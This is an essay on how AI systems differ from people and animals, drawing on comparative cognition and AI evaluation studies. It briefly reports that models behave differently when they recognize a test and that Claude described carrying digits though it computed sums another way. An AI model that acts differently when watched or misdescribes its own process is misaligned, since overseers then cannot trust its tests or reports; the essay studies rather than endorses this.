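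The pressures that shape a system are also harder to separate from the material it is made of than Karpathy suggests. A company can try out two versions of a chatbot on a large number of users because it can copy each version cheaply. Failure doesn't destroy a model, because its developers have a backup. The commercial pressures Karpathy describes depend on the same property of digital hardware that Hinton starts from.

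Karpathy concedes that language models remain rooted in human text. No one selected them for jealousy or fear of death, but they were trained on many accounts of people who had both, and they can reproduce the behaviour. A model can therefore pick up some of the traits in the table's animal rows from its training text. This weakens the inference that a model won't act like an evolved creature simply because it didn't evolve. It also counts against Pachocki's premise of a separate origin.

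### Many copies with the same fault

Copies of an AI model share the same weights, so they are more likely than separate people to make the same mistake. If ten accountants each miss a certain kind of fraud one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If ten copies of one model miss it at the same rate because of a flaw in their shared weights, all ten will miss it together about one time in ten. Real cases fall somewhere between these extremes, since accountants often learn from the same textbooks and copies with different instructions do not behave identically. Still, a second opinion from another copy is a weaker check than it seems, and if a society relied on a few models for medical advice, hiring and security, the same mistake could appear everywhere at once.

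Sameness also has advantages. Developers can run a model through a situation a thousand times from the same starting point, which no employer can do with a job applicant. When they correct a fault, they can replace the weights in every copy they control, but copies that other people have downloaded or stolen keep the fault. Tests are also less informative if the model recognizes them, and Hinton said in Hobart that models already behave differently when they recognize a test.

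Merging would also let the copies share their experience. If a company regularly combined what its deployed copies learned, a patient's remarks to one copy could influence what all the others did, and so could a planted lie. The company chooses whether to do this. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025) covers a September 2025 speech in which Sutton described most machine learning as transferring existing knowledge to "static, non-learning AI". Copies whose weights stay fixed after release have nothing new to merge. Sutton wants systems that keep learning, which would make both shared experience and the spread of planted lies possible.

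The ability to copy AI systems is more permanent, but only on digital hardware. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that specialized analog chips could make networks much faster and cheaper to run by using the physics of each chip. But chips vary slightly, so each network would adapt to its own chip and be lost when that chip failed. *Mortal Computation* (2023) goes further and argues that AI with general abilities may need to be tied to its hardware in this way. Developers who built AI like this would save energy but lose instant copying, which is very valuable commercially. Copying will therefore probably remain normal for as long as companies can afford the electricity.

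### Promises without a lasting memory

A person has one life and remembers enough of it to be held responsible for what she said last week. Karpathy describes a language model as something that starts up from fixed weights, processes some text "and then dies". Its memory is excellent within a conversation. Patel calculated that each token of a conversation uses 320 kilobytes of working memory, about 35 million times as much as is stored in the weights for each token of training text. When the conversation ends, a model without other storage loses everything in that working memory.

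An AI customer-service agent might promise on Monday to waive a late fee. On Tuesday the customer might reach a system with the same weights and manner but no record of the promise. A human clerk might forget too, but she could recognize her own signature, and her colleagues would trust her less if she kept breaking her word. Much of human cooperation depends on people meeting again and remembering how it went last time.

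This difference is a design choice, and developers are changing it. Karpathy points to memory files, notes that a system reads when it starts, which let it carry lessons forward as text without changing its weights. A file can preserve a promise, but someone else can edit it, and the company can later give it to a different model. People who rely on such a promise would do better to hold the company to it, because the company persists between conversations and has something to lose.

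Because an AI system has no single lifetime, switching it off need not be permanent. Hinton says that digital minds can survive the destruction of all their hardware if somebody has stored the connection strengths. In the abstract of his 2025 lecture, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, he suggests that this "may give them a different outlook on life". Operators can also act with less hesitation, because suspending a model, unlike executing a person, can be reversed. They can suspend it on suspicion alone, keep the file and restore it if they were wrong.

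### No body, and a human library

Language models also lack bodies, apart from the machines they run on. They don't get tired from work, and nobody can threaten them with hunger or prison. Their information about burns comes from descriptions. A system that advises people on pain or hard physical work therefore lacks the bodily experience that human advisers can draw on, although descriptions may be good enough for many purposes.

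Hinton thinks a body is useful but not essential for learning how the world works. In Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he says that a system could in principle learn this from strings of symbols alone. For example, a large language model that learns the moves of a game without ever seeing the board will in effect build a model of the board. Vision and the ability to handle objects would make such learning far more efficient. Engineers can add cameras and robot arms, so the lack of a body is another design choice, but these additions would not give the system hunger or hormones. To care for us as a mother does, as Hinton hopes it will, AI would need some substitute for the hormones that reward human mothers.

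These systems seem familiar mainly because they are trained on human writing. A model trained on our letters, laws and arguments can interpret a half-finished request and identify what people usually find insulting. Its training text also contains our prejudices and methods of manipulation. Because the model can imitate almost any writer, a warm tone is weaker evidence of goodwill than it would be from a person.

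Human text could also become less central to AI training. Sutton regards it as a source of bias and says that AI is reaching the limits of what it can learn from it. Supporters of his view can point to AlphaZero, which learned Go without seeing any human games and beat AlphaGo, which had started from them. Karpathy replies that Go is a simple, closed world, and that in late 2025 nobody had an algorithm that could learn from experience alone in the messy real world. He thinks further training could make the systems he calls ghosts more like animals, or could make them less so, until they resemble animals only as planes resemble birds. The more a system learns from its own experience, the less people will be able to rely on a shared body of text to guess what it means or will do.

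## What has the study of animals and infants taught about comparing unlike minds?

A crow or a six-month-old baby cannot say how it solved a puzzle, so researchers have to work it out from what their subjects do. Comparative cognition is the scientific study of how different species perceive, learn, remember and decide. In more than a century of this work, observers have credited animals with abilities they lacked and denied them abilities they had. Anyone who compares an AI system with a person can make the same two mistakes.

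### A horse that did arithmetic

In 1904 a horse called Hans was famous in Germany for answering questions by tapping a hoof. He did sums, told the time, read words and named musical notes. Some people suspected his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, of a trick, but Hans could answer even when von Osten was away. An inquiry that year concluded that his abilities were genuine, as Melanie Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

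The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested whether the horse could answer questions when nobody present knew the answer. *Clever Hans* describes how he showed Hans written numbers that sometimes the questioner could also see and sometimes only Hans could. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of tests when the questioner knew it and in 8% when nobody did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 problems right this way, and 29 when the men repeated them knowing the answers.

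Hans was evidently getting the answers from people, and Pfungst suspected that the horse was watching them. Pfungst tried blinders, but von Osten's first pair was too small. In 39 of 108 tests, nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner, and he did well in those tests. Von Osten counted them as tests in which Hans could not see, which made it appear that the horse was right about half the time without looking at anyone. Larger blinders confirmed Pfungst's suspicion, as Hans scored 89% when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not.

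Pfungst eventually spotted the signal. After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up a tiny amount, and he stopped. Pfungst found that the signal worked even when the questioner's back was turned, although Mitchell, like many who retell the story, says the horse was reading faces.

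He then used the signal to produce wrong answers. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4, kept still until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. The signal also explained why Hans had sometimes seemed to catch his own mistakes. If the jerk came when the hoof was already on its way down, Hans pulled it back in mid-air.

The experiments showed that Hans could not count but could read movements so small that people who watched Pfungst closely never noticed them, an ability much better suited to a horse.

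Researchers have had trouble retaining this lesson. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complained that journals were still publishing animal studies in which an experimenter who knew the answer watched the animal choose. People can cue a chatbot in much the same way. Someone who keeps asking "are you sure?" and stops only when the right answer appears is supplying part of the answer.

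### Dogs that followed the container

A test can also miss an ability that an animal has. Object permanence is the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. *In what sense are dogs special?* traces the animal tests for it to Jean Piaget's work in child psychology. In one version, an experimenter puts a treat in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and then shows the dog the empty container. To pass, the dog has to look behind the screen. Dogs often failed to, and early researchers concluded that dogs lacked object permanence.

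*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) explains that the moving container had distracted the dogs, so they kept track of it instead of the treat. Researchers who used other measures found signs of the ability. *Dogs’ expectations about occlusion events* reports that dogs looked longer, and their pupils widened more, when a ball rolled behind something and failed to come out as it should. They also spent longer exploring the objects afterwards. This is good evidence that dogs expect hidden things to persist, though it does not show that a dog can follow a treat through several hidden moves.

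Psychologists describe such cases by distinguishing performance from competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance as how closely a subject's behaviour meets the standard for success on a task, and competence as the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Hans performed well at arithmetic without being competent at it, and the dogs had some competence that did not show in their performance.

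Language models can be in the same position as the dogs. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether small models were sensitive to grammar. When they asked a model which was the better sentence, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", it often did poorly. The results were often better when they instead compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences, because a model can assign the wrong sentence a lower probability and still be bad at answering questions about grammar.

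Comparisons between people and AI can also be unfair when the two are tested under different conditions. In one study, people beat language models at matching a verb to a distant subject in sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better.

### The helper and the hinderer

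In 2007 J. Kiley Hamlin and colleagues published an experiment that seemed to show infants judging character. Babies as young as six months watched a wooden circle with googly eyes try to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. When the experimenters then offered the infants the triangle and the square, almost all of them reached for the helper. They showed no clear preference in control experiments that tested, for instance, whether they just liked upward movement.

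In 2012 a group led by Damian Scarf noticed that the circle bounced up and down when it reached the top, and thought the babies might have liked the bouncing. The group made versions in which the circle bounced only after the helper's push, only after the hinderer's, or after both. The infants favoured whichever puppet was paired with the bouncing, and split evenly when both were. Hamlin replied in 2015 with new experiments suggesting that Scarf's scenes had made it hard to see that the circle was trying to climb, which infants must understand to recognize the push as help.

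Later attempts to repeat the original result mostly failed. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) had detailed advice from Hamlin for *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, but 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper, exactly the number expected by chance. In 2024, a much larger study across 37 laboratories also found no significant preference for the helper.

That is strong evidence against the hill experiment, but it does not rule out the broader idea. In July 2026 *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reported a positive result using a different story, about a ball, and measuring looking instead of reaching. Looking may be a more sensitive measure. The same year *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* reviewed a decade of work by ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats infant experiments in many laboratories. Some findings held up and others did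 not, and according to the review, larger samples alone cannot overcome the limits of the methods.

This dispute matters to the two-kinds argument. If babies favour helpers before anyone has taught them to, some human decency probably comes from evolution, and a machine without that history would have to get it some other way. That would support Pachocki's warning. But the failed replications weaken a well-known piece of evidence for it, and liking helpers is different from being helpful.

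AI researchers have had a similar but much quicker exchange. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that the language model GPT-3 matched or beat people at analogies such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *pqrs* change to?" Mitchell and Martha Lewis tried the same puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did much worse. Like Hamlin, Webb's group replied that the new test demanded something extra, in this case counting positions, which these models did badly unless they could run a program. Millière and Rathkopf agree that this demand could explain the gap, since a person can glance back at the alphabet.

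### Two opposite errors

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists worried mainly about anthropomorphism, or crediting a nonhuman with human traits on too little evidence. The habit is strong. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of three moving shapes, and nearly everyone described the shapes as fighting or chasing one another.

The usual defence is Morgan's canon, a rule that the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in the 1890s. Under this rule, researchers should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will do. For example, a cat in a latched box may hit the latch by accident, get out, and escape a little faster each time it is put back. Researchers following the rule should not say that the cat understands latches.

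Many philosophers now reject the canon as a general rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* sets out their reasons. "Higher" can mean conscious, conceptual or simply more complicated, and these do not always go together. It is also not obvious which explanation is simpler. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call argued that a single hypothesis, that chimpanzees understand something of what others perceive and want, explains the results of many experiments, while the supposedly simpler account needs a new learned rule for each result.

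Morgan based his canon on evolution, not simplicity. He thought that higher faculties evolve from lower ones and should therefore be rarer in nature. This is a sensible reason for caution when interpreting a cat's behavior, but it hardly applies to a language model, which has no place on the evolutionary tree. The obvious "lower" explanation for a model's success is that it memorized the answer. That is often worth checking, but it fails whenever the model solves a problem whose answer nobody had written down.

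The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the term anthropodenial for the refusal to see humanlike qualities in animals that have them, the opposite mistake from anthropomorphism. The philosopher Cameron Buckner later described a version he called anthropofabulation, in which people judge animals against an exaggerated view of human thinking. For example, a scientist might deny that a chimpanzee reasons because it relies on habits and simple cues, overlooking that people also rely on them when they drive a familiar route to work.

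Millière and Rathkopf find two forms of anthropocentric bias in research on language models. The first, auxiliary oversight, is to assume that failing a test always means lacking the ability. The failure might instead come from an irrelevant demand, as in Hu and Frank's grammar question, or from too little computation. Many models do better when they can write out more intermediate steps, so a model can fail a problem when limited to a few steps and solve it when allowed more. One mechanism may also interfere with another. In a small network that had learned a general method for a kind of addition, memorized answers kept causing errors until further training removed them.

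The second form Millière and Rathkopf describe, mechanistic chauvinism, is to treat any method unlike the human one as a sign that the ability is not real. If a model learns a method of addition that works for all numbers, it can add, even if people use a different method. A model that had only stored a huge table of sums could not, because it would fail on any sum missing from the table. Millière and Rathkopf therefore ask how general and flexible the method is, rather than whether humans use it. On their view, showing that AI works by a different process would leave open whether it is better or worse than people at anything.

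Which error matters more depends on the decision. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that when research on animals will guide policy, scientists should set their standard of evidence partly by the harm each mistake would do. The same reasoning applies to AI. A clinic should demand strong evidence of a chatbot's medical knowledge, because overrating it endangers patients. But for a company deciding how securely to confine an agent, underrating it is the dangerous mistake, so Morgan's canon would be a poor guide.

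### Rules for a fair test

*Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) condenses the lessons of animal research into five principles for testing language models. Mitchell drew on that list and others for her own six principles, which overlap a good deal with the five.

| Rane and colleagues | Mitchell | A case that shows why |
|---|---|---|
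| (no separate principle) | Beware of your own habit of seeing human traits | A monkey's "smile" is a sign of terror |
| Design controls with an adversarial attitude | Doubt all hypotheses, including your own, and control for other strategies | Chimpanzees that seemed to match pictures by one general rule had learned 17 separate ones |
| Check that results survive a change of materials | Invent new variations of test items | Pigeons memorized answers when there were 24 pictures, but learned a general rule when there were up to 768 |
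| Study types of failure as well as scores | Analyse failures and welcome negative results | Dogs went wrong by following the container |
| Keep behaviour and mechanism apart | Be curious about mechanisms | Meerkats give their pups injured prey to practise on, perhaps without any idea of what the pups know |
| Meet the subject where it is, and note its limits | Consider performance and competence separately | Infants may forget a hidden toy before they manage to reach for it |

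Researchers say that meerkats "functionally" teach, to describe what the behaviour achieves without making a claim about what the animal understands. Rane and colleagues suggest using the term the same way for AI. A model that passes tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs would be said to have a "functional" theory of mind until someone learns how it passes them.

Mitchell studied how AI models solve abstract puzzles and found that they sometimes reached the right answer by a rule the puzzle's designers had not intended. She thinks AI researchers too rarely check for this. They often report only an accuracy score, and conference reviewers tend to dismiss careful replications as lacking novelty. Mitchell built part of her own early career on a negative result, explaining why one of her adviser's hypotheses had failed.

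### If A beats B and B beats C

To try out their principles, Rane and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on transitive inference. An example is concluding that A beats C because A beats B and B beats C, even if A and C have never met. Animals that live in groups can use this to work out who outranks whom, and researchers have studied it in rats, pigeons, monkeys and wasps.

In the first experiment, each prompt described the order of seven items in words, as six neighbouring pairs, and then asked about pairs in all combinations. The items were animals ranked correctly by size, animals ranked in reverse, or random strings of characters. The prompts also alternated between "bigger than" and the sign ">". These differences should not affect someone who reasons only from the stated order. In the review draft of the paper, GPT-4o scored 97% with correctly ranked animals, 92% with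 random strings and 78% with the reversed animals.

The drop for reversed animals suggests that the model's knowledge of real animals interfered with the logic. People have the same weakness and reason worse from premises they know to be false. GPT-4o was also more accurate with items that were further apart in the ranking, as people, pigeons and macaques are. A shared pattern of errors is better evidence of a shared process than a similar score would be, although two systems can show the same pattern for different reasons.

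The second experiment used a method designed for animals. The model saw two unrelated words, chose one, and learned whether it was correct. It received no ranking and no word such as "bigger". Seven words had a hidden order, A to G, and the model practised only on neighbours, with A right against B, B right against C, and so on. It had ten trials on each of the six pairs and learned them within three to five. The researchers then tested it on new pairs such as B and F. They avoided A, which had always been right, and G, which had always been wrong, because a subject could choose correctly between those without any inference. B and F had each been right in some trials and wrong in others.

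GPT-4o scored 40%, roughly what guessing would give. Rane and colleagues conclude that it had no general ability to make transitive inferences.

That claim may be too strong by the standard of their own fifth principle. The model could have failed to make the inference, or it could have failed to notice that the words formed a ranking. It had handled random strings well when told the order. The experiment does show that success with a ranking stated in words did not carry over to a ranking the model had to work out from feedback, and anyone who ran only the first test would have missed this. The result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which would need to be tested separately.

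### Matching people at scale

Most such studies test a few models on one kind of task. For *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead collected 258 experiments on human common sense from 100 published papers and gave them to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. The experiments cover how people judge blame, guess what others are thinking and predict how objects will move, among other things. A single computer file specifies each experiment and generates the versions for people and for models. This addresses the unfairness that Lampinen found, because people and models get closely matched instructions, materials and answer options.

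CogGym measures whether models answer as people do, rather than whether they answer correctly. Many of the questions, such as how much blame someone deserves, have no correct answer. For each experiment, the researchers compared the average human response to each item with the model's, and calculated *R*², the square of the correlation between the two sets of averages. An *R*² of 1 means the averages rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

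| Type of material | Best model's *R*² | One half of the people against the other |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The last column shows how closely a model could reasonably be expected to agree with people, given that people disagree among themselves. Larger models came closer, but agreement improved much more slowly with size than scores on tests of mathematics, science and programming did. Wu and colleagues suggest that training with rewards suits subjects in which a computer can check the answer, which it can't do for a verdict on blame.

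There is no sign that the models differ from people because they are better at the tasks, though only 11 of the experiments came with accuracy scores, too few to settle the matter. On those, people averaged 79% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that could easily be chance. Poor human data do not seem to explain the gap either. When the researchers repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, the new averages matched the original ones with an *R*² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini.

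CogGym's questions about blame and permission are more relevant to coexistence than its questions about falling blocks. But even if a model's answers to the blame and permission questions matched people's perfectly, that would show only that the model can predict human judgements, a skill useful to both a considerate assistant and a swindler. CogGym also leaves out repeated games and other situations in which each side responds to what the other has just done, which make up much of living together.

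### Crows, apes and cuttlefish

Different structures can do the same job. A bat's wing is a hand with long fingers, a bird's is a modified forelimb and an insect's is an outgrowth of its outer skeleton. Biologists call this convergent evolution, in which separate lineages facing similar problems evolve similar solutions.

Minds seem to converge too. Western scrub jays, which belong to the crow family, hide food in many places and remember what they hid, where and when. They do not go back for a worm that will have gone bad. Cuttlefish also remember what they ate, where and when, although their ancestors separated from those of birds more than 550 million years ago. In the best-known pair, crows and apes, researchers have reported insight and causal reasoning, even though much of a crow's forebrain consists of clusters of cells and has nothing quite like an ape's six-layered cortex.

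We therefore cannot infer what a brain or a computer chip can do just from the difference between them. Voudouris and colleagues use the term "cognition thesis" for the general idea that cognition can arise in many differently built systems if their parts are arranged in the right way. But the philosopher Paul Griffiths warns that convergence is hard to establish, because researchers seldom know enough about the problems an animal's ancestors faced or the constraints on how its mind could develop. Some scientists also doubt that crows have insight at all.

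Convergence depends on having a similar problem to solve. Crows and apes both had to find food that was hard to get at. A language model has to predict what people write, so we would expect it to converge with us on abilities that help with this, such as following an argument or guessing what a character will do next. We have less reason to expect it to converge on abilities that help keep a body fed. We also have less reason to expect similar conduct, since two species can be equally good at using tools and treat strangers quite differently.

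### Shared ancestors and shared books

Animal researchers can draw on shared ancestry when they compare minds, and AI researchers can't. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor six to eight million years ago, so when both use tools in a similar way, a good first guess is that they inherited some of the same mechanisms. This reasoning has some force even for horses. A rider who sees a horse shy at a flapping bag can reasonably infer fear, because horses and people both descend from a long line of animals that survived by fleeing danger.

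This reasoning doesn't work for a language model, whose similarity to us comes from our writing. That gives some reason to expect it to have concepts like ours and to know what we find rude or frightening, but it is a poor reason to infer a feeling or a motive. A model that learns to predict human text will produce humanlike words about fear whether or not it has anything like fear. The horse's behaviour was better evidence because the horse could not have learned it from written descriptions of fear.

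The text used to train a language model may also include a famous experiment, its published results and years of argument about both. Hans had no advance knowledge of Pfungst's experiments, and the infants had not seen the puppet videos before they were tested. Mitchell adds that even if the exact question was not in the training text, a model may be able to piece together an answer from similar ones.

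To find out how much this affects CogGym, Wu and colleagues showed models the materials from 175 experiments and asked for the title of each paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of them, about 17%, and most models did far worse. The researchers then analyzed three models separately, including Gemini, and none matched the human answers significantly better on the experiments whose titles it came closer to naming. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model could fail to recall a paper's title and still remember its results. New variations of old experiments are a safer check, as long as they don't also add a new difficulty.

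In other ways a language model is a better subject than any animal. It does not get bored, and researchers can look inside it and alter what they find. But they have less time to study it. The debate over Hamlin's first study of babies, from 2007, can continue because today's six-month-olds are much like those tested then. A company may replace a language model within months, before anyone has noticed an overlooked detail that might explain its results, as the bouncing circle might explain Hamlin's.

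## Do people and AI systems solve the same problems in the same way?

Two systems can reach the same right answers through different processes, as the two pocket calculators illustrated, and even shared mistakes can have different causes, so evidence from inside a system is better. Researchers can record every number a language model computes while producing an answer and change any of them to see what happens, which nobody can do with a brain. But there are billions of these numbers, and they are hard to interpret.

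### Adding 36 and 59

Most people learn at school to add 36 and 59 by carrying. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gets 95 without writing out any steps. It found that the model neither recalled a memorized answer nor used the school method.

To see how the model added 36 and 59, researchers looked for "features", which are patterns of activity in the network that respond to something a person can recognize, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced which features switched on which others and found two paths running at the same time. On the rough path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 switched on a feature for a sum near 92. The exact path used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ended in 5. The model then combined the two results to get 95, the number ending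 in 5 that is closest to 92.

The researchers also tested whether the last-digit feature affects the model's output. In the full analysis, published on the site Transformer Circuits Thread, the same feature is active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960. The model predicts 1995 as the year. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

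When asked how it had got 95, Claude described the school method, including carrying the 1. The researchers think the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, whereas training shaped its mental arithmetic directly, without such text to copy.

This is the clearest example of an unhuman method, but it is easy to exaggerate the difference. Many adults wouldn't carry the 1 either, but would add 36 and 60 and subtract 1. People also memorize the sums of single digits, as the model has, and they often give mistaken accounts of how they reached an answer. The model does seem unusual in estimating the sum and finding its last digit separately, at the same time, and then combining the two. The example also covers only small sums in one model, and Anthropic says its method captures just a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

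### Numbers in pieces

Some oddities in a model's arithmetic come from how it receives the numbers. Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. Many tokenizers cut long numbers into groups of up to three digits, starting from the left. The model then receives the sum 9876 + 543 as 987, 6 and 543, and has to write the correct answer, 10419, as 104 and 19.

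A person would line up the two numbers from the right. The model's pieces don't line up, because 987 stands for 9,870 while 543 stands for 543, and the answer is split in a different place again. The model has to work out what each piece is worth from the length of the number. It also writes from left to right, so it has to write 104 before the digits that determine what to carry. If it wrongly added the two leading pieces, it would get 1,530 and might answer 15306, a mistake someone working in columns would be unlikely to make.

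Developers can avoid many of these mistakes by using a tokenizer that gives every digit its own token, or by letting the model run a calculator program. Adding commas to long numbers can also help, because the digits are then grouped from the right. A person who had to add in Roman numerals would make odd mistakes too, but those mistakes wouldn't be evidence that Romans had a different kind of mind.

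### The right answer by another rule

How a model receives a problem also affects how it solves puzzles made of coloured grids. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler set of 480 puzzles about 16 basic ideas, such as inside and outside. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave these puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They asked each model for the new grid and the rule in words, and compared the results with those of people who had done the same puzzles.

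The best model, o3, got 77% of the grids right, and people got 73%. But for correct grids, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time and people about 90%, as Mitchell, who worked on the study, writes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a line. People saw the puzzles as pictures, but the models received a code in which each colour was a number, such as 2 for red and 3 for green. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appeared least often, put them in numerical order and take the second smallest. This gave the right answer, but a person would be unlikely to think of it, because red does not come before green in a picture. The models used the order of the numbers even though the designers had meant them to be arbitrary.

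The gap between 70% and 90% is less certain than it looks. The researchers could not classify the rule for about 19% of the people's correct grids, because it was unclear or missing. Another 7% came with an unintended or wrong rule. That leaves 74%, so the figure of about 90% seems to cover only the rules the researchers could classify. Nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts if they had to read the grids as numbers. Beger and colleagues accept this, and say they are challenging the assumption that a high score on ARC proves humanlike abstraction.

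ConceptARC also relies on the models' own accounts of their rules, so it is good evidence about the rules that models can state but weaker evidence about the steps they take. The researchers checked these accounts against the grids and found that they matched in over 90% of the cases they examined. But Claude's account of carrying the 1 in the addition example would have passed the same check, since carrying also gives 95.

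Scores can also understate a model's ability. When o3 received pictures instead of numbers, it got only 29% of the grids right, even with software tools, but it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles.

In a newer study, *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles and recorded each model's internal state after it had read the examples. They then measured how often two puzzles that called for the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, produced more similar states than two puzzles that called for different operations. Chance would give 50%. The figure reached 73% for Qwen3.5-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Grouping the puzzles by idea, such as inside and outside, gave about 65%. The model therefore seems to have general categories that apply across very different puzzles, though they match the operations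 more closely than the ideas behind the puzzles. The study did not show that the model uses these categories to find its answers.

### How to sell a model expensive jam

Choosing what to buy is closer to ordinary life than reasoning about grids, and economists have a detailed theory of how people do it. Pedro Bordalo and colleagues argue that a shopper first uses cues such as the place to decide what sort of purchase this is. Jam seems like a treat in an organic farm shop and a staple in a convenience store. That judgment then determines how much the shopper focuses on quality and on price.

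In the theory, a shopper picks the fancy jar if the weight on quality times the difference in quality is greater than the weight on price times the difference in price. Suppose the fancy jar is 3 points better and costs 2 points more. With equal weights, the shopper buys it because 3 is more than 2. If being in the convenience store doubles the weight on price, the comparison becomes 3 against 4, and the shopper buys the plain jar.

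*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, September 2026) tested 12 language models on about 140,000 choices of this sort. Some prompts suggested a treat and others a routine purchase. Every model chose the expensive product more often after a treat cue, and the average model did so more than twice as often. The cues had the most effect when the kind of purchase was unclear, as the theory predicts for people.

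The researchers then varied prices and quality slightly to measure how strongly ten of the models responded to each. A treat cue should make a shopper care less about price and more about quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes, while 62% showed one without the other and 12% showed the opposite of both. If each change were equally likely to go either way, about 25% would show both by chance.

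The models made humanlike choices without the shift in attention that is supposed to produce them in people. We would expect this if a different process led to similar results. But Sun and colleagues compared the models with a theory and did not give their questions to people. If the theory is wrong about people's attention, the study has not found a difference between people and models.

### What goes with what

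The evidence so far suggests that people and AI systems solve the same problems differently. But the best evidence for similarity comes from comparing which things they treat as alike. Someone shown a violin, a cello and a hammer will probably pick the hammer as the odd one out. From enough of these choices, a researcher can draw a map that places similar things close together. A language model can do the same task, and the researcher can compare the two maps without knowing how either system works.

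*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a large study of this kind, in which Du and colleagues analysed 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments of 1,854 objects from people and two older models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. The models' maps strongly resembled the human one. Many of their dimensions made sense to people, such as how animal-like something is, and the maps also matched activity in brain areas that respond to particular categories of things. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) extends the method to 77 models, with 35,000 judgments from each, to find out which features of a model make its map more like ours.

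Agreement between people and models is weaker for less concrete things. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), models matched people's ratings of individual sentences fairly well, but matched people less well on which sentences were similar. GPT-4 came closest, but models still agreed with people less than people agreed with one another, including on sarcasm and young people's slang.

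Researchers can compare the internal states of two AI systems directly, without asking them questions. One measure counts how many nearest neighbours the systems share for each item. If one system's two nearest neighbours for "violin" are "cello" and "guitar", and the other's are "cello" and "bow", they share one of two, so the score is 0.5. The scores are then averaged over many items, and an average of 1 means that the two systems have the same neighbours for every item.

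### Are large models converging?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure to support its proposal that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's comparison of what we perceive to shadows on the wall of a cave. Under this hypothesis, pictures and text are like two sets of shadows cast by the same world, and large enough models would recover that world.

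One argument for expecting AI systems to converge is that the more tasks a system has to do, the fewer ways there are to do all of them well. Brains face many of the same tasks in the same world, so this reasoning also suggests some convergence between AI and people, which would count against the first step of the two-kinds argument.

The evidence was suggestive. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models about 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, although neither kind had necessarily trained on the other's material. But the highest score was only 0.16, where chance would give about 0.01 and perfect agreement would give 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 was strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with much left to explain.

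Several groups tested the idea in 2026. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) noticed that large models can look similar just because they are large. Their states contain more numbers, and researchers have more layers to search for the best match. To measure this effect, the researchers shuffled the pairs so that each picture had the wrong caption, then used the scores from the shuffled pairs to correct the real ones. After the correction, the convergence of the maps as a whole largely disappeared, but agreement about near neighbours remained.

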